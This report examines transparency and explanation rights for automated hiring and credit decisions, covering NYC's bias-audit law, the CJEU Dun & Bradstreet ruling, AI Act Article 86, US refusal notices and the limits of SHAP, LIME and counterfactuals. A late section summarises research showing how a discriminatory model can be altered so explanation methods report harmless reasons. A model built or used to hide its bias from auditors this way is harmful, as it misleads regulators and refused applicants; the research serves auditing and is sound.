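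The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied. Applicants seldom know that a tool has rejected them, and those who tried to complain might not have got through. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

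The Comptroller also reviewed 32 published audits that the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had identified one. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include routing complaints properly and asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

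Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised pricing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

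The law has had some effect even without fines. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools. This reduces bias from algorithms but may not reduce discrimination, because the law does not require audits of the people who screen applicants instead.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers can point to competition, lawsuits, security and cost. Each of these justifies some secrecy, but probably much less than most of them practise.

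Mamirov and colleagues note that details of a model's training methods, data and architecture can help competitors. Yet IBM disclosed enough for outside researchers to replicate its training data. The three companies at the top of the index all sell mainly to other businesses, so openness may help them win customers. OpenAI and Google arguably have more valuable secrets to protect than IBM does. But this would not justify withholding error rates for women and men, which are of very little use to a competitor building a model. Developers can also show trade secrets to a regulator in confidence, as the AI Act provides for technical documentation.

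The fear of lawsuits is well founded. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a published list of training sources could help other authors sue. Those authors have reason to demand the list, since they can't enforce their rights if they don't know that a company used their work.

Employers in New York face the same problem with bias audits. A low impact ratio could serve as evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year at most. They point out that the law has no safe harbour, a rule that would protect employers from liability for what they disclose. Such a rule would probably encourage employers to publish more audits, but applicants harmed by a biased tool might lose their best evidence.

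Security is a good reason to withhold a few things, such as how a company protects its model from theft or which prompts get past its safeguards. It doesn't justify withholding most of the information the index covers. Knowing where a company licensed its news articles or how many people use its chatbot doesn't help a hacker.

Thorough documentation takes staff time, which is a fair excuse for hobbyists but a less convincing one for companies that already publish 200-page system cards. Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third in the index, though they are much smaller than Google and Meta. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is organisational, because engineers, safety researchers and communications staff each hold some of the information and often work separately.

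### The case for independent audits

Disclosure is of limited use if nobody checks it, and critics object that disclosure rules reward good writing over good testing. Developers get points on the Stanford index for publishing information, whether or not the underlying practice is good. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues attribute this to effort. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each topic was covered in detail, so a well-written but false account could get full marks.

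The New York audits support this objection. Some auditors and software companies made broad claims based on poor data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They warn of "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a biased system look respectable. But they could spot many of the faults, including selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants printed beside them, only because employers had published the tables.

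An auditor with access to the model can run it on applicants the developer didn't choose, try several cut-offs and look for groups the developer left out. New York's financial regulator had comparable access to a bank's records when it investigated the Apple Card. Auditors under Local Law 144 usually have less access because most employers rent their tools. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the supplier's software or training data.

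Developers of foundation models rarely offer full access either. Stanford HAI reports that IBM is the only one of the 13 companies that lets outsiders such as auditors examine its training data. Some of the others allow outside groups to test a model before its release. This testing can reveal how the model behaves but not what data it was trained on.

Even auditors with access may misreport what they find, because employers choose and pay them and they may fear losing the next contract if the results are bad. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution which found that both regulated companies and outside auditors had supplied false data. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself or repeating a sample of their tests, although the New York department would have needed more expertise to do so. Companies will also worry about leaks, but they could let auditors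 test the model on the company's own computers without taking a copy.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend several cheaper improvements. Employers would submit audits to a public website in a standard format, state which version of the tool the auditor tested, and keep old audits available. Some employers currently post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erases the earlier results.

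Wright and colleagues would also change the law to require an audit of any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. They want employers to publish results for their human reviewers too, because an applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.75 for the software might otherwise ask for human review and get a reviewer who is even more biased.

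## What explanation does the law owe a person who is turned down?

Bias audits compare groups of applicants, so even a thorough one would not show why a bank or an employer rejected a particular person. EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The AI Act adds another right, although it may be of little use before December 2027.

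### A phone contract for €10 a month

The main EU ruling on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

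CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. If a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can generally also give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also shown her a score indicating very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

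In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but it refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

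The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU and asked, among many other questions, whether information counts as meaningful only if it lets the person check whether the decision was really based on it.

### What the court required

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, because otherwise she could not contest the decision effectively. A company cannot avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complex.

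The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The court held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so the formula on the expert's list would not have been enough. It suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score shown to CK differed from the assessment behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

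This right covers only solely automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling makes this harder. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The right would probably still not cover decisions by a loan officer who reads the whole file and often disagrees with the model.

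### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this blanket exclusion, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

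This seems a reasonable compromise. Competitors do not get the formula, and the company can no longer end the discussion by calling it secret. However, the person may have to contest a decision without seeing all the evidence, and the authority needs staff who can examine a model. The procedure can also be slow, which would deter most people in a dispute over a €10 phone contract. More than five years passed between CK's victory in the Austrian federal court and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

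### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit or hiring model. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

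The deployer owes the explanation, so a person refused a loan would ask the bank, even if another company built the model. Article 86 excludes the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient generally could not use Article 86 to get an explanation of a diagnosis.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one important way. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, points out that the article also covers decisions in which a person takes part. A loan officer who reads the whole file before deciding would still have to explain what the model contributed.

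The right in Article 86 appears to be in force already, but it is unclear when anyone can first use it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113* (2024), the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for certain listed parts, which do not include Article 86. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III for Annex III systems, according to the final text published by the Council of the EU (2026), but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the changes, confirms that 2 August 2026 remains the starting date for provisions that lawmakers did not postpone.

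A bank could still argue that it has no duty to answer yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The Omnibus's exemption for older systems also covers deployers, so on a literal reading nobody could use Article 86 against a private bank before December 2027. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have listed Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The bank's argument looks stronger, and the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim until a court decides.

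### US refusal notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit. A lender must either send the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, so she doesn't have to know already that she has a right to ask.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises the requirements in Regulation B, which implements the act, and in the regulation's official interpretations. The notice must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a principal reason or say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If the age of her car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if she cannot see what it has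 to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

Congress required lenders to give reasons so that applicants could correct mistakes or improve their credit, and because lenders who have to explain their decisions may be less likely to discriminate. These rules cover only credit. Some other US laws require notices in particular cases, such as when an employer rejects someone because of a credit report. From 2027, Colorado will require notices after adverse decisions in several other fields.

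The CFPB's 2022 circular applied the rules to complex models. It stated that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender using the checklist of common reasons in the agency's sample forms may not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or its location.

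According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day because it no longer wanted to issue guidance in general. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the CFPB did not question what any of them said in its notice of withdrawal.

The withdrawal probably changes less than it appears to, because the circulars were policy statements that created no new duties. The requirement to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B. The three changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 do not concern these notices, according to the summary in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders have lost a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply the rules to a model they cannot explain, and the agency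 may be less likely to take action.

States can act instead. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The Attorney General's Office alleged, among other things, that Earnest had broken federal credit law by sending inaccurate and non-specific refusal notices. The notices allegedly failed to give the real reasons because of limitations in the design of the lender's system (National Law Review, *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*). Earnest denied the allegations (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025), so the case does not establish what a court would require.

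### Three notices for the same refusal

Suppose a nurse applies to the imaginary bank for a personal loan. The machine-learned model estimates her risk of default at 9.4%, above the cut-off of 8%, and the bank refuses her without human review. It could send her any of these notices:

- A formula: "Your probability of default is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the sum of the outputs of the 412 decision trees in the attached file. For you, *s* = −2.27 and *p* = 9.4%. We refuse applications above 8%."
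- A list of reasons: "We refused your application mainly because you are using 92% of your credit card limit, you made two late payments on your car loan in the past year, and you started your current job four months ago."
- A change that would have led to approval: "We would have approved your application if you had owed €2,100 on your credit card instead of €4,600 and everything else had been the same."

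| Notice | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act | US credit law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| List of reasons | Possibly, with more on how the bank used her data | Probably, if it also describes the model's role | Yes, if the reasons are accurate and include every principal one |
| Change leading to approval | A court may accept it | Probably not by itself | Probably not by itself |

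The formula is the most complete of the three notices and the least useful. A programmer with the attached file and the nurse's data could reproduce the result exactly, but the nurse would learn only that her risk was too high. US law similarly rejects this notice because it amounts to telling her that she missed the required score.

The list suits US law best. In the EU, the bank would probably also have to say which other kinds of data the model used and how it combined them, because the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure as well as the result.

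The third notice is the most practical for someone who wants to apply again, but it can leave out the main reason. Even if the late payments counted most, the bank might mention only the card debt, because the nurse can still reduce that debt but cannot undo a late payment. In the United States, the bank would have to disclose the late payments too.

A bank that lends in both places could send the second and third notices together, add a short description of the data and the model's role, and tell the applicant how to ask for human review. The result would still be short enough to read.

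### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

None of these laws sets a test for whether the reasons in a notice are the ones that determined the model's output. The CJEU requires disclosure of the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires disclosure of the factors "actually considered or scored". Like Article 86, though, neither specifies how a lender should show that the reasons are accurate or how much error is acceptable.

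Checking is easy with a points score. But the bank's machine-learned model scores all 240 inputs, so the rule on "actually scored" factors excludes only reasons that come from outside the model. It is harder to establish which of the 240 were the principal reasons, because that depends on how the bank measures an input's influence, and different methods can produce different rankings. If one method puts the card debt first and another puts the new job first, the bank could send whichever list it prefers, and the nurse would struggle to prove that it had broken the law.

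The CFPB came closest to addressing this in a footnote to its 2022 circular. It noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB didn't explain how to validate them, and it has since withdrawn the circular.

The Vienna court had asked the CJEU almost exactly this question. The CJEU answered it together with two others by describing what an explanation must contain, but did not give CK a right to enough information to check the explanation herself. She can check whether the company holds her correct date of birth or address, but not how much either one counted. A data protection authority could investigate further, because it can demand all the information it needs from the company. But CK had grounds for suspicion only because the good score she was shown contradicted the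 refusal. If the company had sent a plausible list of false reasons, she might never have questioned it.

The third notice is the easiest to check. Someone with access to the model can enter a card debt of €2,100, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the estimated risk falls to 8% or below. Even if it does, the card debt may not have been the main reason for the refusal, because the nurse might also have been approved for a smaller loan or after a year in her job.

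Lawmakers have a reason not to prescribe a particular method: a better one may replace it. A regulator could still require lenders to rerun the model on a sample of refusals with the stated factors set to typical values, and report how often the decision changes.

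## How are a complex model's decisions explained, and how reliable are the explanations?

When a lender's model combines hundreds of inputs, the lender usually needs a post-hoc method to find the principal reasons it has to state for a refusal. The best-known methods for models that score people are Shapley values (SHAP), local surrogate models (LIME) and counterfactuals. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which SHAP was among the most widely used methods.

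These methods help developers find faults in a model, but they are weak evidence of why it refused a particular person. The main reason identified can change with the method, its settings or chance, and a dishonest company can make a biased model look fair.

### Shapley values

SHAP gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among the players who cooperated. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and they divide the gap between this applicant's result and the average result of a reference group. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

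φ(*i*) = Σ (|*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)!/*d*!) × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*))

Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. To calculate *v*(*S*), the software takes people from the reference group, replaces their values for the inputs in *S* with the applicant's, runs the model and averages the outputs. The last bracket is therefore the change in the average output when the applicant's value for *i* is added to those for *S*. The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* when all the inputs are arranged in random order.

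Suppose a model uses only income and debt to estimate the probability that the bank will refuse an applicant. Its average estimate for all applicants is 0.40, and its estimate for this applicant is 0.90. The average estimate is 0.60 when her income is combined with other applicants' debts, and 0.50 when her debt is combined with their incomes.

Income and debt can be added in two orders, which count equally. If her income goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60. If it goes in after her debt, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90. Income therefore gets the average of 0.20 and 0.40, which is 0.30. Debt gets the average of 0.10 and 0.30, which is 0.20. Together they account for the whole gap of 0.50, and income is the main reason.

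If the bank instead compares her only with other low-income applicants, the model and her application stay the same, but the reference group's average becomes 0.70.

| Applicant's own values used | Reference: all applicants | Reference: low-income applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Debt only | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.30** | **0.05** |
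| **Shapley value of debt** | **0.20** | **0.15** |

Debt is now the main reason, because her income hardly distinguishes her from the people in the new reference group. Neither calculation is wrong, but one explains why she did worse than applicants in general, and the other why she did worse than people with similar incomes. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that the reference is typically an average output or the output for a chosen baseline input. She can't tell which comparison the bank made from a refusal letter that lists only "income" and "debt".

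Calculating exact values is impractical for a large model, because the number of sets doubles with every additional input. With the imaginary bank's 240 inputs, the formula has about 9 × 10⁷¹ terms per input. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a random sample of the sets and of the reference group. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, avoids sampling the sets, but the bank still has to choose a reference group.

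### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. It works in four steps:

1. The software creates many artificial applications by slightly changing the real one.
2. It runs the complex model on each of them.
3. It gives more weight to the artificial applications that are closest to the real one.
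4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the complex model's outputs and reports the inputs with the largest weights.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises:

Σ π(*x*′) × (*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the complex model, *x*′ is an artificial application, π is the weight for closeness and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs *g* uses. One version of SHAP minimises an expression of the same form, but its weights come from Shapley's theory, whereas in LIME the developer sets them by rule of thumb.

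For the applicant above, LIME might estimate that an extra €1,000 of debt raises the probability of refusal by 4 percentage points, and an extra €1,000 of income lowers it by 2. This describes the effect of small changes to her application, whereas SHAP compares her with other people. The two methods could therefore give different main reasons and both be right.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how well LIME's simple model fits the complex model, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The median was 0.545, so in a typical case the simple model captured only a little over half of the variation in the complex model's outputs nearby. For a fifth of the explanations, R² was below 0.5. SHAP's values added up almost perfectly to the output in the same experiment, but the paper points out that they do so by construction, so this doesn't show whether they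 are stable.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of a rejected application that the model would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. The software looks for the smallest change to the application that would change the decision.

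The developer has to define the "smallest" change, for example by deciding whether €1,000 less debt is a bigger change than another year in the same job. A different definition can produce different advice. The developer also has to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Software usually finds counterfactuals by trial and error, so it may miss the smallest change or alter more inputs than necessary. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a way to remove unnecessary changes. Across four datasets and twelve models, the method achieved the same effect with 26% to 45% of the original changes. A list of ten changes would shrink to three to five, a more realistic number for an applicant to act on.

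A counterfactual is easy to check, but the result holds only for that exact application. Suppose the nurse's letter says the bank would have approved her with a card debt of €2,100. She might assume that €2,000 would also be enough, but a complex model's output can jump up and down between neighbouring values, so she could be refused again. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a random forest whose decisions change again just beyond the counterfactual.

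### The same application can get different reasons

SHAP's random sampling can change the explanation even if the bank runs the same model on the same application twice. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Alice", whom a credit model confidently rejects. In one run, the top three reasons were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

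Alice's case is extreme, and stability varied widely between datasets. Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, using a sample of 100 people as the reference group. With one type of neural network and a credit dataset of 45,000 people, the top reason differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On a German credit dataset of about 1,000 people, the usual top reason ranked first in about 96% of runs.

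By a common measure of distance between two explanations, the numbers behind the rankings rarely changed much. The rankings changed because several inputs had nearly equal values, so a small error could swap their order. This matters for refusal letters because they list the top reasons without the numbers. A bank could reasonably treat near-ties as equal and disclose more of them.

Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation and reporting how much the results vary. A single run explaining 9,000 predictions took about 24 hours on one powerful graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per prediction. At that speed, a bank could repeat the calculation five times for each refusal letter, but a study of its whole loan book would be slow.

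Making SHAP more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. One common shortcut, replacing the reference group with a few typical cases, made repeated runs agree much more often. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the larger credit dataset, the top three reasons it gave differed substantially from those based on the full reference group.

Explanations can also change when the input changes only slightly. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored the robustness of explanations for a neural network. On data about bank customers and home equity loans, LIME and SHAP both averaged below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability. DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal structure, scored much higher.

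Retraining a model can also change the explanation of its decisions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied models that differ only in the random choices made during training. The ranking of inputs by importance was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets because some inputs are correlated. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information, so one version of a model may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on the ratio, with similar accuracy. They proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order.

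Their remedy is to average the importance of each input over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Inputs that the models use interchangeably are then ranked as tied. The average is useful for describing how a type of model generally works, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter, because a single model refused the applicant and that model may actually have relied on her income.

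### Disagreement without an answer key

Developers often use several methods to explain a prediction and find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed a bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in the applicant's favour.

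Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on German loan applicants, possibly because that dataset has 20 inputs instead of seven. They disagreed most on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of the image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

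In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

Explanations are hard to improve because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare them with. Researchers can build an artificial model whose important inputs they know, but they don't have that knowledge for a bank's model. According to the BIS institute's paper, there are also no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

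Part of the problem is that asking for "the most important reason" is imprecise. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace common failures, including disagreement between methods, to assumptions that users rarely state, such as the choice of reference and the way the software changes the inputs. They argue that the results can be interpreted only relative to those assumptions. A more specific question can have a checkable answer. If the nurse asks whether the bank would have approved her with half the card debt, the bank can check by running the model with that amount.

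### What the attribution theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using SHAP values to predict what would happen if an input changed can be no better than guessing. People often read the values this way, for example by taking a large value for debt to mean that paying off debt would help.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the gap between the model's output for the applicant and the reference average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input on the way from a reference case to the real one.

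Two conditions also apply. First, the reference group must include people whose value for the input lies outside the range of changes under study. If the question is what happens when debt changes by up to €1,000, for example, some people's debts must differ from the applicant's by more than €1,000. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave in either of the ways being compared near the applicant, while following straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this second condition.

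A case with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose debt is the only input, the reference average is 0.40 and the applicant's probability of refusal is 0.90. Any complete method must give debt a value of 0.50. In one model, paying off €1,000 would lower her probability to 0.80. In another with the same average, paying off the same amount would raise her probability to 0.95. Debt's value is 0.50 in both models, so she cannot tell from it whether paying off €1,000 would help.

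With more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs of models still exist for any two kinds of local behaviour. They express the result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, the shares of positive and negative cases that a test gets right. For any test that uses only the attribution, in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test based on the explanation correctly identifies 80% of the cases in which paying off debt would help, it may also wrongly flag at least 80% of the cases in which paying off debt wouldn't help. Someone who ignored the explanation and answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

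Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on neural networks trained on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simpler methods that measure only the model's local sensitivity sometimes did much better on tables of data, but there was no way to know in advance when they would work.

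Günther and colleagues extended the criticism to counterfactuals and other methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other people. If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of any size, neither a SHAP explanation nor an ordinary counterfactual is informative. Collecting many explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently complex tree can match all of them and still treat everyone else differently.

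Explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its decision tree has a limited depth. The bank's model adds up the outputs of several hundred small trees, so its complexity is limited and its explanations are probably somewhat informative. The theory doesn't yet measure how informative they are, and a refused applicant seldom knows the limit on the model's complexity.

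### Explanations that hide bias

The problems described so far can affect even an honest company. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP list harmless reasons. They started with three models that based decisions only on race or sex, then altered them to mislead the explanation methods. Two of the models used American data, one on criminal defendants and the other on crime in different communities, and the third used German data on loan applicants.

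LIME gave a harmless input as the top reason for every test case in the two American datasets, which covered defendants and communities, and for 91% of the German loan applicants. SHAP did so for 84% of the defendants, all of the communities and 85% of the loan applicants. When the altered model used two harmless inputs as decoys, SHAP was fooled less often, giving something other than the protected characteristic as the top reason in only about 70% of the American cases.

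The altered models kept discriminating. Those built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original models in every test case, and those built to fool SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases. An auditor who compared the decisions for real people by race or sex could therefore still have found the bias.

A company can also mislead customers without changing the model, by trying several explanation methods or reference groups and sending whichever reasons sound best. The obvious safeguard is to require the company to commit in writing to one method and reference group before it explains any decisions.

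### What the methods are good for

Developers can use an explanation as a clue to check. For example, if the bank had mistakenly trained its model on calls from the collections department, SHAP would probably rank those calls near the top for many borrowers, and a developer could spot the mistake. If the explanation were wrong, the developer would lose an hour checking it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on tasks of this kind, including experiments where people chose between models and improved an untrustworthy one. Günther and colleagues also consider explanations useful for finding errors and exploring data, even when they are not informative in the formal sense.

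The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out these uses. It concerns what an attribution reveals about how the model responds to a changed input, and it doesn't apply to simple enough models. For example, most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, although LIME failed some of the same experiments.

Its practical lesson is to test the specific question directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to detect whether it is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. The test would never raise a false alarm and would catch a real effect more than 90% of the time, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows very quickly with the number of inputs that change together, so the bank could not test every combination of 240 inputs this way. But one run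 is enough to test a single proposed change, such as lower card debt.

Some explanations come with guarantees. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, SHAP recovers each effect exactly, measured against its average in the reference group. If the software can prove that a counterfactual is the smallest possible change, the applicant knows that any smaller change would leave the refusal in place. However, Günther and colleagues point out that practical searches for counterfactuals do not guarantee the smallest change. The Anchors method produces a rule, such as "card use above 90% and two late payments", and the share of cases matching the rule that get the same decision. If that share is 100%, the rule reliably predicts what will happen to other people who match it.

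Recent work tries to add guarantees to existing methods. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that can certify the stability of explanations from any attribution method. The tests used images and text, so its value for loan applications has yet to be shown. A stable explanation could also be consistently wrong, as the shortcut with typical cases suggests.

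Sarpong and Commey make a more modest proposal that is easier to adopt, a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. If the bank kept a similar record with each refusal, including the reference group, software version and random seed, an auditor could reproduce the reasons and see how they change under other reasonable settings.

### What a list of reasons can prove about discrimination

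Suppose a lender's model has sex as an input. In the standard version of SHAP, an input that the model ignores gets a value of exactly zero, so if an exact calculation gives sex any other value, the model must use it. This would be strong evidence in a disparate treatment case. The evidence is weaker if the lender used a variant of SHAP that accounts for correlations, which can give a large value to an input that the model ignores.

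A value of zero for the applicant's sex does not rule out discrimination by the lender. Being a woman might raise the estimated risk when combined with one set of inputs and lower it with another, and the effects could cancel out in the average. A safer test is to change the applicant's sex, leave everything else the same and run the model again. Even then, a difference for one applicant doesn't show how the model treats women in general.

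Most lenders leave race and sex out of their models, but another input may stand in for them. An explanation could list a customer's bank branch as a reason for a decision without showing that the branch stands in for ethnicity. An investigator would need data on who uses each branch to show that. Caraker and colleagues warn that audits which look for such stand-ins by ranking SHAP values are unreliable when inputs are correlated, because retraining the model can reverse the conclusion. Inputs that stand in for race are correlated with other inputs almost by definition.

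The reasons given for individual decisions cannot replace a comparison of selection rates between groups. If a bank refuses 40% of women and 20% of men, and card debt is the main reason for half of the refusals in each group, the reasons look identical even though the bank refuses women twice as often.

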